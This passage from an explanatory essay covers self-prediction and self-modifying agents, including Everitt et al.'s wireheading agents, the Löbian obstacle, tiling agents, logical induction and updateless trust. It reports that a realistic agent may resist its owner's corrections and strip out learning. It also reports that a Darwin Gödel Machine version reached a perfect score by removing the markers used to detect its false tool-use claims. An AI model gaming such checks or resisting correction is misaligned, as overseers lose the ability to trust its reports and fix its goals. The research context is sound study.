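The experiments give some support to her side. The shoppers at the hardware store thought about the difficulties, and their forecasts were still too high. In a study that Dunning describes, people expected that a service offering savings tips and monitoring their spending would make almost no difference to whether they kept to their budgets, because they meant to save anyway. But the service made people about 11% more likely to reach their goals. Someone who won't predict that she may fail has little reason to sign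 up for help.

### Tied to the mast

Hieronymi thinks the best response to an unhappy case is to find a way to do what you should after all. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He expects that he will try to go to them when he hears it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast beforehand. A parent who can't let a child cry can leave the house and put her partner in charge. Procrastinate can bet a friend that he will finish the review.

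The ropes take away one of Ulysses' options, so he can predict that he will sail past the Sirens, but he bases this prediction on the strength of the knots rather than on his norms. A bet leaves Procrastinate free not to write and makes not writing more expensive. He still has to decide to write, but he now has a better reason to do so.

Betting on yourself to act can also leave you worse off. Suppose the van hirer has only a 25% chance of loading the van, so hiring it is worth 200 × 0.25 − 60 = −£10. She could give a friend £50 to keep if she stays in bed. If that raises her chance of loading the van to 80%, the plan is worth 160 − 60 − 0.2 × 50 = £90. But if her chance stays at 25%, the plan is worth −£47.50, which is worse than hiring the van without the bet. The plan is better than not hiring a van only if the bet raises her chance above 44%. The survey experiment suggests that she might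 start with something cheaper, such as asking a friend to ring her in the morning.

When no such method is available, the alternative is often to settle for second best, as Procrastinate does if he declines. Some people would tell him to accept and fight the prediction as hard as he can. Hieronymi thinks this would be irresponsible, because his failure would harm the editor. She does recommend fighting the prediction in the case of Oedipus, who learned that he was fated to kill his father. He had no better plan, and he never lacked the will to resist. The Fates had to deceive him to make the prophecy come true.

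Sometimes a person reaches the moment of temptation with no plan. She still has to decide, since doing nothing would also be a decision. If the prediction was right, she will either change her mind about what she should do or choose something she still believes she shouldn't. Ulysses didn't need to know whether the song would change what he valued or weaken his will, because the ropes would hold either way.

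## What happens to the prediction if the agent can rewrite its norms?

Suppose the heating program can edit the file that holds its rule. As before, it writes "boiler on at 6:00" in its log at 5:50. At 5:55 it replaces the rule with "never use the boiler", and at 6:00 it leaves the boiler off. It follows the rule it has at 6:00 but breaks the one it had when it made the forecast.

When an agent asks what it should do, it may be asking which action its present norms single out, or which action it will end up endorsing, whatever its norms are by then. The four-premise argument is about present norms, so it needs the premise that those norms are stable. If the agent should instead do whatever it ends up endorsing, a rewrite changes what it should do along with what it does, so the argument can drop that premise, but the prediction becomes useless.

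### A question that any answer would satisfy

Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) is a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarized Yudkowsky's view of ethics as follows: "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected the summary. To explain why, he imagined an AI whose programmer has told it to do what he wants, and whose utility function gives these scores:

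| What the programmer wants | What exists | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 of X | 20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 of Y | 60 |

At first the programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to get. The AI does best by making him strongly want Y and then making a lot of Y, which might be something as durable as iron atoms.

Yudkowsky thinks nobody can patch this design. If the programmer puts a limit on the scores, the AI still has a reason to make him want something it can supply with near certainty. If he forbids the AI to change him, it can't talk to him, because talking to people changes them. If he forbids particular ways of changing him, it has a reason to look for other ways. One commenter suggested holding the programmer's desires fixed and letting only the contents of the world vary. As long as he weakly wants X, the AI would then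 score making X at 20 and making Y at 0, so it would make X.

Yudkowsky thinks that is closer to how people judge the future. We don't think a future is good merely because the people in it want what they have. If we did, we would ask someone to make us want something easy to get.

Yudkowsky compares the two ways of judging to two calculators. When you press 2, + and 3, an ordinary calculator works out what 2 + 3 is. The other works out what it will display, so it could display 7 and be correct. He thinks that a person who asks what she should do is like the ordinary calculator. Her question is something like "What will save my people?", though far longer and impossible for her to write out in full. If her question were "What will I decide to do?", any decision would be right.

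The odd calculator can truthfully predict that it will display the right answer, but nobody can work out from this whether to expect 5 or 7. The heating program has the same problem if it should do whatever it ends up endorsing. As long as it complies with the norms it has at 6:00, "I will do what I should" is true whether it keeps its rule, reverses it or deletes it. To learn whether the boiler will be on, it would first have to predict which rule it will have, and its norms were supposed to supply that prediction.

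A fixed standard can still allow change. Yudkowsky accepts that moral arguments can alter our deepest values, and even what we count as a moral argument, provided that the changes grow out of a particular starting point. Ord asked whether someone whose preferences change meant something different by "should" before the change, or was wrong either before or after it. He also suggested that a person might approve on Monday of the values she will have on Tuesday, and on Tuesday of those she will have on Wednesday, but not approve on Monday of her Wednesday values. Such an agent approves of each change as it makes it, but can't infer from this that it will stay close to its starting point. And if its norms require it to follow good arguments wherever they lead, it may comply perfectly and still not know what it will do, because it hasn't heard the arguments yet.

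### Changes that people welcome

Another commenter doubted that people avoid changing their desires to make them easier to satisfy. The commenter noted that some people study ascetic philosophies to want less, and asked whether anyone would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake.

The usual reply separates instrumental values, which a person holds because they help her get something else, from final values, which she holds for their own sake. Someone who takes the pill wants pleasant drinks and good health both before and after taking it. The pill changes only which drink gives her both. If she knows today that she will take the pill tomorrow, she can use her final values to predict that she will order vegetable juice on Friday, even though she can't stand it now.

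The ascetic is harder to explain this way. He may start out wanting comfort for its own sake and end up not wanting it at all. A defender of the reply could insist that he only ever wanted comfort as a means to contentment, but with enough ingenuity one could say that about any change. The commenter who gave the reply admitted that it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to test. The commenter also wondered whether people can make small changes to their final values without understanding the dangers. For example, someone who hates the other side in a conflict might suppress any sympathy she has for it and become an extremist, which her earlier self would never have chosen.

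It is an open question how stable people's final values are. A program's final values are lines in a file, so it can at least check whether a proposed rewrite would change them. Whether it would make the rewrite depends on how it values the future.

### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model this choice in discrete steps. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, a piece of information from its environment. The action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it chooses the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be its present one. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy directly. In both versions, it can make any change at any time.

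The utility function u scores each step from 0 to 1, and later steps count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is:

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where u₁ is the score for the first step, u₂ for the second, and so on. The total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Suppose it has 100 games left, each win is worth 1, and we ignore discounting. If it keeps its utility function, it expects to win 60 games. If it types the command, it will later score all 100 games at 1, but it will have no reason to play well and will win only 5. So the rewrite is worth 100 by the new utility function and 5 by the old one.

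Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, and assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it rewrites.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that its rewritten self will choose the later actions.

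They evaluate the command differently:

| Agent | Keep | Rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Realistic | 60 | 5 | Keeps |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each of them. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that scores every outcome 1 is always optimal, because it gives the maximum total of 1/(1 − γ). Afterwards the agent is equally satisfied with anything it does in the world. They suggest that in the worst case it would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and might be hard to stop.

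The ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two plans that differ only in a rewrite, so it has no reason to type the command or to avoid typing it. It may type the command by chance and then win 5 games when it expected to win 60.

The realistic agent makes only harmless rewrites if it starts out choosing optimally. A rewrite that would make its later self choose worse after some percept, by its present standards, has a lower expected value than leaving the policy alone, because the model gives every percept a positive probability. The agent therefore rejects any such rewrite, so its self at the next step also chooses optimally by the original standards. That self rejects bad rewrites for the same reason, and so does its self at every later step.

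The theorem allows the agent to change the text of its norms, and the forecast still holds as long as the agent goes on choosing what its original norms single out. For example, it could halve all the scores in its utility function, which would leave every choice the same, or adopt a policy that plays badly only in positions it will never reach. If two moves are equally good, a rewrite might change which of them it plays, but in that case uniqueness had already failed because the original norms didn't single out one move.

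Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier result of this kind. It describes an agent that rewrites itself only if doing so strictly increases the value of its future by its present standards, and proves that the agent never rewrites itself. Everitt and colleagues don't require a strict increase, so their agent may break ties arbitrarily. They show that every optimal policy is safe, whereas Hibbard showed only that a safe optimal policy exists.

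An agent that keeps its norms may still surprise its designer. The chess agent's present utility function counts the reward it receives, so even a realistic agent might tamper with the program that runs the chessboard to get the reward without winning. It would be doing what it should do according to its norms, and a designer who predicted good chess would have misread those norms.

### An argument for stability

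The realistic agent can use its norms to predict that it will keep them:

1. Whether to rewrite its norms is a choice, so its norms apply to it.
2. By its present norms, any rewrite that would make its later choices worse is worse than no rewrite.
3. The agent complies with its norms when it chooses whether to rewrite them.
4. Therefore it won't make such a rewrite, and its later choices will still be the best by its present norms.

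This agent no longer needs a separate assumption that its norms will stay stable, because that follows from its compliance with them and its ability to work out what a rewrite would do. But it still has to assume that it will comply, now at every step from the forecast to the action.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler object to step 2. They argue that abandoning a goal isn't a failure of means-end rationality, because the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so on their view she never failed to act on a goal she had.

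A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies with a simplified version of one of their own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up something she needs to get one.

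The critic is right if Marian wants the wall to be blue. Her goal then gives her a reason to press the button, whatever she will want tomorrow. But if she only wants to avoid failing at goals she still has, losing the goal doesn't count as failure, and she has no reason to press the button. Southan and colleagues don't claim that agents will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. But their objection shows that skill in pursuing goals isn't enough to guarantee stability. The agent's norms must also apply to what happens after it stops holding them. A program can check this by finding in its code which utility function it uses to score later steps.

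The argument for stability also depends on several facts about the agent and its surroundings:

- The agent must foresee what a rewrite would do. Everitt and colleagues assume that it knows. If the chess agent thought the command only changed the color of the board, it might type it.
- Nobody else may change its norms. The heating program's owner can lower the threshold at 5:55 whatever the program thinks of the change.
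- Its norms mustn't change by accident. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.
- Its surroundings mustn't reward it for a rewrite. If an opponent would resign 80 games on seeing the new code, the rewrite would win at least 80 games instead of 60, and the realistic agent would make it.

A realistic agent has a reason to resist its owner's changes, even when the owner is correcting a mistake in the original utility function. It may also resist changes its designers planned from the start. If they meant its utility function to improve as it learned what they wanted, later versions would pursue the wrong things by the standard of its initial function, so it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It might also remove a rule like AIQI's that makes it try actions at random, because random actions usually lower its expected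 utility. A designer who predicts from its current code that such an agent will keep learning and exploring could be wrong about both.

### Small lapses and large changes

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when an agent is only nearly perfect. If it sometimes chooses an action that is worse than the best one by up to ε, the value it can lose, measured after t steps of possible rewriting, is roughly:

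ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 after 23 steps, about 1 after 45, and the full 10 after 67.

Discounting explains the growth. Losing everything from step 67 onwards is a loss of 10 measured at step 67, but only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or a little under 0.01, measured at step 1. An agent that overlooks differences of 0.01 can therefore accept a rewrite at step 1 that will ruin all its choices from step 67 onwards.

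Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous. Suppose an agent always makes the choice it judges best, but its utility function differs by 0.01 from the one its designers intended. Its possible loss is about 0.2. If an error of the same size is instead in its beliefs about the environment, its possible loss is about 1.65. Neither figure grows the longer the agent runs. The agent never makes a rewrite it judges to be bad, so its errors stay roughly as large as they were at the start.

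These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would do this badly. They also assume that the agent can make any rewrite at any time and that nobody can correct it. But the result gives a self-modifying agent a reason to be cautious about predicting its distant future decisions, because a lapse in compliance while it is choosing its norms can make every later prediction wrong, whereas a lapse under fixed norms makes only one wrong.

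### The Russian who expects to change his mind

People seldom choose to change their final values. More often the values fade, and judging rewrites by present norms does not protect against this. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me", and says that if he loses them, she should think of her husband as a corrupted later self.

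The young man judges his future as a realistic agent does. He would refuse a pill that would make him a contented landlord. He knows what he should do with the land, and he may be completely reliable about acting on his principles. He is afraid that he will do what he then thinks he should, and keep the land, not that he will be weak-willed like Professor Procrastinate. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that his ideals will fade before he inherits, his credence that he would freely give the land away should be about 0.3, however strong his reasons for doing so are now.

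The young Russian is guarding against a middle-aged self who would keep the land, so by "should" he obviously doesn't mean whatever he ends up endorsing. If he did, the middle-aged landlord would be right to keep it. He might still welcome some changes of mind. If he learned that the peasants would be better off with wages than with land, he could keep the land out of the same concern for them that now makes him want to give it away. But a man whose ideals have merely faded may also believe that he has learned something, so the young Russian can't rely on his later self to tell the difference.

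Taking his own words literally doesn't help the Russian make his forecast. On that reading, he ceases to exist when he loses his ideals, so he will have them for as long as he exists. Parfit's view of personal identity gives this idea some support. He thinks that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as those of memory and character, which can weaken over time, so it can be natural to speak of earlier and later selves. But someone with the Russian's name will inherit the estates either way. The Russian would have to predict whether he will still exist by then, and his evidence about that is the same as his evidence about whether his ideals will last.

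In Parfit's story the ideals fade, and in middle age the husband asks his wife to revoke the document. A person can normally release someone from a promise made to him unless something like addiction or extreme stress clouds his judgment, and the husband's judgment is clear. But Parfit thinks the wife may still regard herself as bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and in a sense he no longer exists to release her.

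Beck (1989) objects in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit applies his principles selectively. If a promise binds only the self who makes it, the young man can't sign away land that a later self will inherit. Beck supposes that about twenty years have passed, so the wife will have changed too, and her promise may no longer bind her. She may not still be his wife, because Parfit compares her husband's change to a death, and marriage vows end when a spouse dies.

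Beck's objection is about who is bound by what, but his point about the wife also matters for prediction. The young Russian can't infer from his own norms what he will do with the land, so he relies on what his wife will do. He expects her to refuse because she should keep her promise. This assumes that in twenty years she will still think she should keep it.

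## Can an agent trust the decisions of its rewritten self?

An agent whose norms never change may still have trouble predicting itself if it gets better at reasoning. Suppose the heating program's one fixed norm is to heat the house as cheaply as possible without letting the pipes freeze. It can replace itself with an upgrade that has the same norm but reads weather forecasts and compares far more schedules. The old program needs to check that the pipes will be safe before it installs the upgrade. But it can't work out which schedule the upgrade will pick on a given night next January, because it doesn't have the forecast for that night and couldn't compare so many schedules in time if it did.

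### Vinge's principle

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If you could always predict where Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. But the better a chess program is, the more confident you can be that it will win.

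The principle is about predictions that arrive in time to be useful. A reader of the entry objects that anyone could predict Deep Blue by working through its code on paper, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person working through one position a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing its moves. Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection* that they looked at how it searched through possible games and concluded that it was trying to win and would do so effectively. An agent that designs its own successor has to reason the same way. It can make general claims, such as "every action the upgrade takes will keep the pipes safe", but it can't check each action.

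Much of the work on this problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit. In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein list reasoning about successors as one of four problems in designing highly reliable agents. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they ask how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is.

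### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve building very similar agents, which then do the same. They call this tiling because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest way to build such an agent fails.

Suppose the heating program takes an action only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe, meaning that the pipes won't freeze as a result. The upgrade follows the same rule and also uses T. The old program now considers installing it:

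1. Installing the upgrade is an action, so the old program has to prove in T that it is safe.
2. The old program can't list the upgrade's future actions. But it can read the upgrade's code, so it can prove that the upgrade will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
3. To conclude that the upgrade's actions will be safe, it needs to get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe", whatever b turns out to be.
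4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that this step holds for an action b only if it also proves "b is safe".
5. So if T could supply step 3 for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including switching the heating off all winter.

In the same way, a system that trusted all its own proofs would prove every statement. So if T is sound, the old program can't complete step 3 and rejects the upgrade, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

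The old program would also refuse to move its own code, unchanged, to a new computer, so this result doesn't depend on the upgrade being more intelligent. On a strict reading of its rule, the program can't even justify leaving itself running until tomorrow, because its decisions tomorrow will also rest on proofs in T.

The obstacle disappears if the old program can see the upgrade's proofs. If the upgrade proves that tonight's schedule is safe, the old program can follow the proof and reach the same conclusion. It lacks only a general guarantee about proofs it hasn't seen. But if it had to check every proof before the upgrade could act, it would need to keep running as a supervisor, and the upgrade could never do anything that the old program was too slow to check.

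### Successors with weaker systems

A formal system can include axioms stating that a weaker system is sound without contradicting itself. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every statement P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P". Let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₃ can complete step 3 for an upgrade that uses T₂, because an axiom of T₃ lets the program infer "b is safe" from "T₂ proves that b is safe". That upgrade can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The series ends there because T₀ has no soundness axioms.

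A program that starts with T₃ can therefore rewrite itself three times. With one rewrite every night, T₃₆₅ would last a year. The designer could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, which would last more than two million years, so running out of systems needn't be a practical problem.

The greater drawback is that each version must accept fewer axioms than the one before, so it may be unable to prove that a schedule is safe when its predecessor could. If mathematicians discovered a useful new axiom, no version could adopt it merely because a later version would reason better with it. It also seems odd that an agent could trust only successors that are worse than itself in this respect.

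### Leaving the job to the next version

A designer might try to avoid the decline by finding some other way for each version to trust the next. This can go wrong too. Suppose the boiler needs cleaning once, on any day, and that cleaning is a small nuisance that the program would like to put off. The program installs a new version of itself every night. Each version cleans the boiler unless it can prove that a later version will do it. Suppose also that each version trusts whatever the next one proves. Today's version can argue:

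1. Tomorrow's version will either clean the boiler or prove that a later version will clean it.
2. If it cleans the boiler, the job gets done.
3. If it proves that a later version will clean the boiler, that is true, because its proofs are trustworthy.
4. Either way, a later version cleans the boiler, so there is no need to do it today.

An agent can put off cleaning a boiler because it has proved that a later version of itself will clean it. If every later version reasons the same way, the boiler never gets cleaned, even though each version has proved that it will be. This is the procrastination paradox, in which an agent trusts its successors so much that it can put off an important task forever. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, present it as the counterpart of the Löbian obstacle, in which an agent trusts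 its successors too little to justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

The van hirer could fall into a similar pattern without any formal logic. Suppose she tells herself every Friday that she will certainly load the van next Friday, so it's fine to stay in bed today. The van then stays empty because she trusts her later self. Her friends would soon notice, but the heating program never observes anything that refutes its proof, because on every day the cleaning could still happen later.

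The series of weaker systems avoids the paradox because the version that uses T₀ has no successor it trusts to clean the boiler, so it has to do it itself.

### An unspecified number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a system that doesn't weaken with each rewrite. One of their constructions, which Benja Fallenstein suggested, adds a symbol κ to arithmetic. It stands for a whole number, but the axioms don't fix which one. For every statement about κ, the system has this axiom:

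If κ > 0 and this system proves the statement for κ, then the statement is true for κ − 1.

The heating program now takes an action only if it can prove that the pipes will be safe for κ days, starting today. Suppose it is deciding whether to install an upgrade tonight that uses the same system and the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the program proves directly that the pipes will be safe today. Tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the pipes will be safe for κ days from tomorrow. By the axiom, such a proof implies that they will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. Adding today gives κ days, so the program can approve the upgrade. The upgrade can approve its own successor in the same way, and the system never gets weaker.

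Löb's theorem doesn't make every statement provable here, because the axioms guarantee the system's proofs only for a number smaller than κ. We can show that the axioms are sound by induction on κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, so everything the system proves is true for 0. If κ is 1, the axioms require only that what the system proves is true for 0, which we have just shown. The same reasoning applies to 2, then 3, and every later number.

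Since the proof works for every value of κ, an outsider can conclude that the pipes will be safe for any number of days. The program can't even prove that κ is more than 0, because its axioms would be equally true if κ were 0. So if it must finish a task within κ days, such as cleaning the boiler, it has to allow for κ being 0 and do the task today. This prevents procrastination, but it also stops the program from waiting until tomorrow when it has a good reason to wait.

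Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say they have only partly solved the puzzles about rational agents that underlie the obstacle. They extend their methods to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows, but call their extension to probabilities and expected utility very crude.

### Credences instead of proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the obvious counterpart for credences of Löb's theorem, which is about proof, is false. The counterpart would be that a reasoner that can prove "if my credence in P is at least 0.99, then P" can also prove P.

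Armstrong's counterexample uses a statement that the reasoner can disprove, such as 0 = 1. The reasoner's credence that 0 isn't 1 is arbitrarily close to 1. If it knows this, and knows that its credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that its credence in 0 = 1 is below 0.99. It can then prove "if my credence in 0 = 1 is at least 0.99, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false, but it still doesn't prove that 0 = 1.

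An ordinary formal system can't do the same thing with proof in place of credence, because it would have to prove its own consistency. The reasoner with credences can do it because its knowledge of itself is slightly imprecise. The usual proof of Löb's theorem needs the step from "I can prove P" to "I can prove that I can prove P". For credences, the reasoner has to allow a margin of error at this step, and any margin above zero, however small, makes the rest of the proof fail.

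This removes an argument that self-trust is impossible, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to trust itself. It also requires a reasoner with consistent credences about its own credences. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a framework for such reasoners in 2013, but no real computer could run it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that a computer can run, though far too slowly to be practical. This reasoner, called a logical inductor, gives credences to mathematical statements and revises them day after day as it calculates. We can treat its credences as the prices at which it will buy or sell bets on those statements. It sets these prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

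Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner comes to trust its later beliefs. Suppose its credence that schedule 7 is the cheapest is now 0.5. Given that its credence next month will be above 0.9, its present conditional credence is at least about 0.9. Roughly, if it kept giving its later beliefs less weight than this, a trader could buy bets from it cheaply now and sell them back for more next month. This is close to what the heating program needed at step 3, with "I will be at least 90% confident that b is safe" in place of "T proves that b is safe".

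The theorem gives only limited assurance to an agent about to rewrite itself. It holds in the long run, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoner trusts itself by any given day. It also covers only the later beliefs of the same reasoning process, and the rewritten agent may reason differently. Finally, a logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't choose actions, so an agent built around one would still need a decision rule and a reason to trust that rule.

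### When an agent has no reason to rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility would leave its later decisions alone. On their definition, you trust another agent, or your later self, if you wouldn't prefer to modify it. They ask the same question about trust between people and AI systems, including whether an AI would be content to let people modify it.

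Many agents don't trust themselves in this sense. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $10. If it lands tails, she gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10. An agent that would refuse then has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay.

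Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this problem because the agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues study two versions. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a single plan that sets its response to every situation it could face. They prove that this agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if its environment is fair, meaning that the agent's results depend on what it does and not on how its code produces that behaviour. The environment would be unfair if, for example, an opponent resigned on seeing certain code.

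They don't find this result very satisfying. An agent that has already chosen all its later actions doesn't have to trust its later self to choose anything, so the theorem avoids the difficulty that Vinge's principle raises. Also, no powerful agent could work out all its future actions in one calculation.

In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each situation separately. This is more realistic, but its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose you ask the agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, and ask again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it has a credence of 0.8 that it pressed red the first time, red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × 10 = $2. So it presses red, although it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both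 times.

Demski and colleagues could simply assume that such problems don't arise, and one of their theorems does. But they object that the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it thinks its decisions are good. In their main theorem, the agent reasons about how it will decide. Take the program that will search a million options tomorrow, and suppose it could rewrite itself today so that it takes option 17 without searching. Adapted to this case, the argument is:

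1. Rewriting itself to take option 17 is worth no more than leaving its code alone and taking option 17 anyway.
2. Taking option 17 is worth no more than taking whichever particular option looks best today.
3. The program expects that taking the winner of tomorrow's search will be worth at least as much as that.
4. The option that looks best when it considers tomorrow's choice alone is also the best one to combine with what it does today.
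5. It is certain that, if it leaves its code alone, it will take the winner of tomorrow's search.
6. So the rewrite is worth no more than leaving its code alone.

The result is consistent with Vinge's principle because the program never has to know which option will be chosen. But the certainty in step 5 is the compliance premise held with a credence of 1. The theorem therefore shows that an agent has no reason to interfere if it is sure it will follow its decision rule and thinks well enough of the results, but not how an agent could become sure that it will follow the rule.

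Step 3 is also demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The program with a million options can tell how good its choice will be because it knows how the values are spread. But suppose it has already found an option worth 0.999 and thinks there is a 1% chance that tomorrow's search will crash and leave it with nothing. Searching is then worth at most 0.99, so it should wire in the option it has found, just as the van hirer asks a friend to get her out of bed.

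The theorem covers only rewrites that change the agent's response to a single situation and can't force another rewrite. Demski and colleagues expect they can relax this restriction a good deal, but not remove it for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences.

They would also like to replace the theorem's idealized credences with those of a logical inductor. One difficulty is that an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, which for a logical inductor can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. They suggest several extra conditions that might solve this, but they haven't proved that these are enough.

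A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken step 3 by allowing the agent to misjudge how good its later choice will be and to be slightly wrong about the steps that follow. If its proofs hold up, these errors only add together, so with errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, the agent could prefer a rewrite by at most 0.04. Under further assumptions, the errors shrink towards zero on average as the agent learns. One way to guarantee this is for the agent to keep trying every combination of choices, but less and less often.

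This result looks much better than that of Tětek and colleagues at least partly because each rewrite here changes only one choice. Their self-modifying agent could accept a rewrite that ruined all its later choices, so a small lapse could make it lose almost everything. The follow-up also assumes that the agent and its successor have the same credences. If the successor forms beliefs in its own way, as an upgrade usually would, the agent needs a method for comparing that way with its own, and finding one remains an open problem.

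### Proving changes or testing them

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program starts with one method for acting in the world and another for searching for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, its utility function and what it knows about its environment. It runs a rewrite only after proving that making the change now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for a better one. Schmidhuber shows that, if the axioms are right, every rewrite is the best choice in that sense.

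A Gödel machine can make some rewrites without trusting itself in general. If it finds a faster way to sort a list, it can prove that the new code gives the same results in less time. But the benefit of a rewrite that improves its search for future rewrites depends on whether the statements it proves later will be true, and it can't assume this of its own formal system. Requiring a justification for every change makes the machine safe in one sense, but may also prevent it from ever making the changes that would help it most.

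Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) drop the demand for proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, on the grounds that proving most useful changes beneficial is impossible in practice. Their system consists of programs that use a language model to write code, including their own:

1. It picks a program from an archive, favoring those that have scored well or have few descendants.
2. The program looks at tasks it failed and rewrites its own code to do better.
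3. The system tests the new version on a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new version still works as a coding program, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Keeping weaker versions matters because some are ancestors of the best ones. After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The programs' changes to their own code included better tools for editing files.

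Testing gives a good estimate of how often a new version succeeds on tasks like those in the test, but much less information about rare failures. If a rewrite causes a disaster once in every thousand tasks, it has about an 82% chance of getting through 200 test tasks without one. A version can also score well for the wrong reasons. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop a program from falsely claiming to have used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the false claims.

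In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that a program that can modify itself should accept a change only if it comes with a proof, and that progress in software verification and language models makes this more practical than it used to be. The proof can be about one property that every change must preserve, such as never sending the boiler a setting above 80°C. That is far easier to prove than an increase in expected utility, and the program that checks the proof can stay the same throughout. The agent can't conclude from such a proof that its new version will make good decisions, but an owner might reasonably care more about the boiler not overheating.

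### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Critics of the research on Löb's theorem point out that people predict their own later behaviour all the time, and that nobody has shown why an AI should find it harder. Defenders reply that people don't reason purely by formal proof, and that we don't understand how people come to trust themselves well enough to write a program that does it. This reply is fair, but it implies that the obstacle is specific to one way of building an agent. It also overstates how reliable human self-trust is, since about half of the students who said they would buy a daffodil didn't buy one.

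Critics also note that engineers routinely prove facts about what programs will do, although Turing showed that no method works for every program. Defenders answer that engineers' tools handle only limited kinds of programs and never have to assert their own soundness. An agent deciding whether to hand control to an equally powerful reasoner has to assert something similar.

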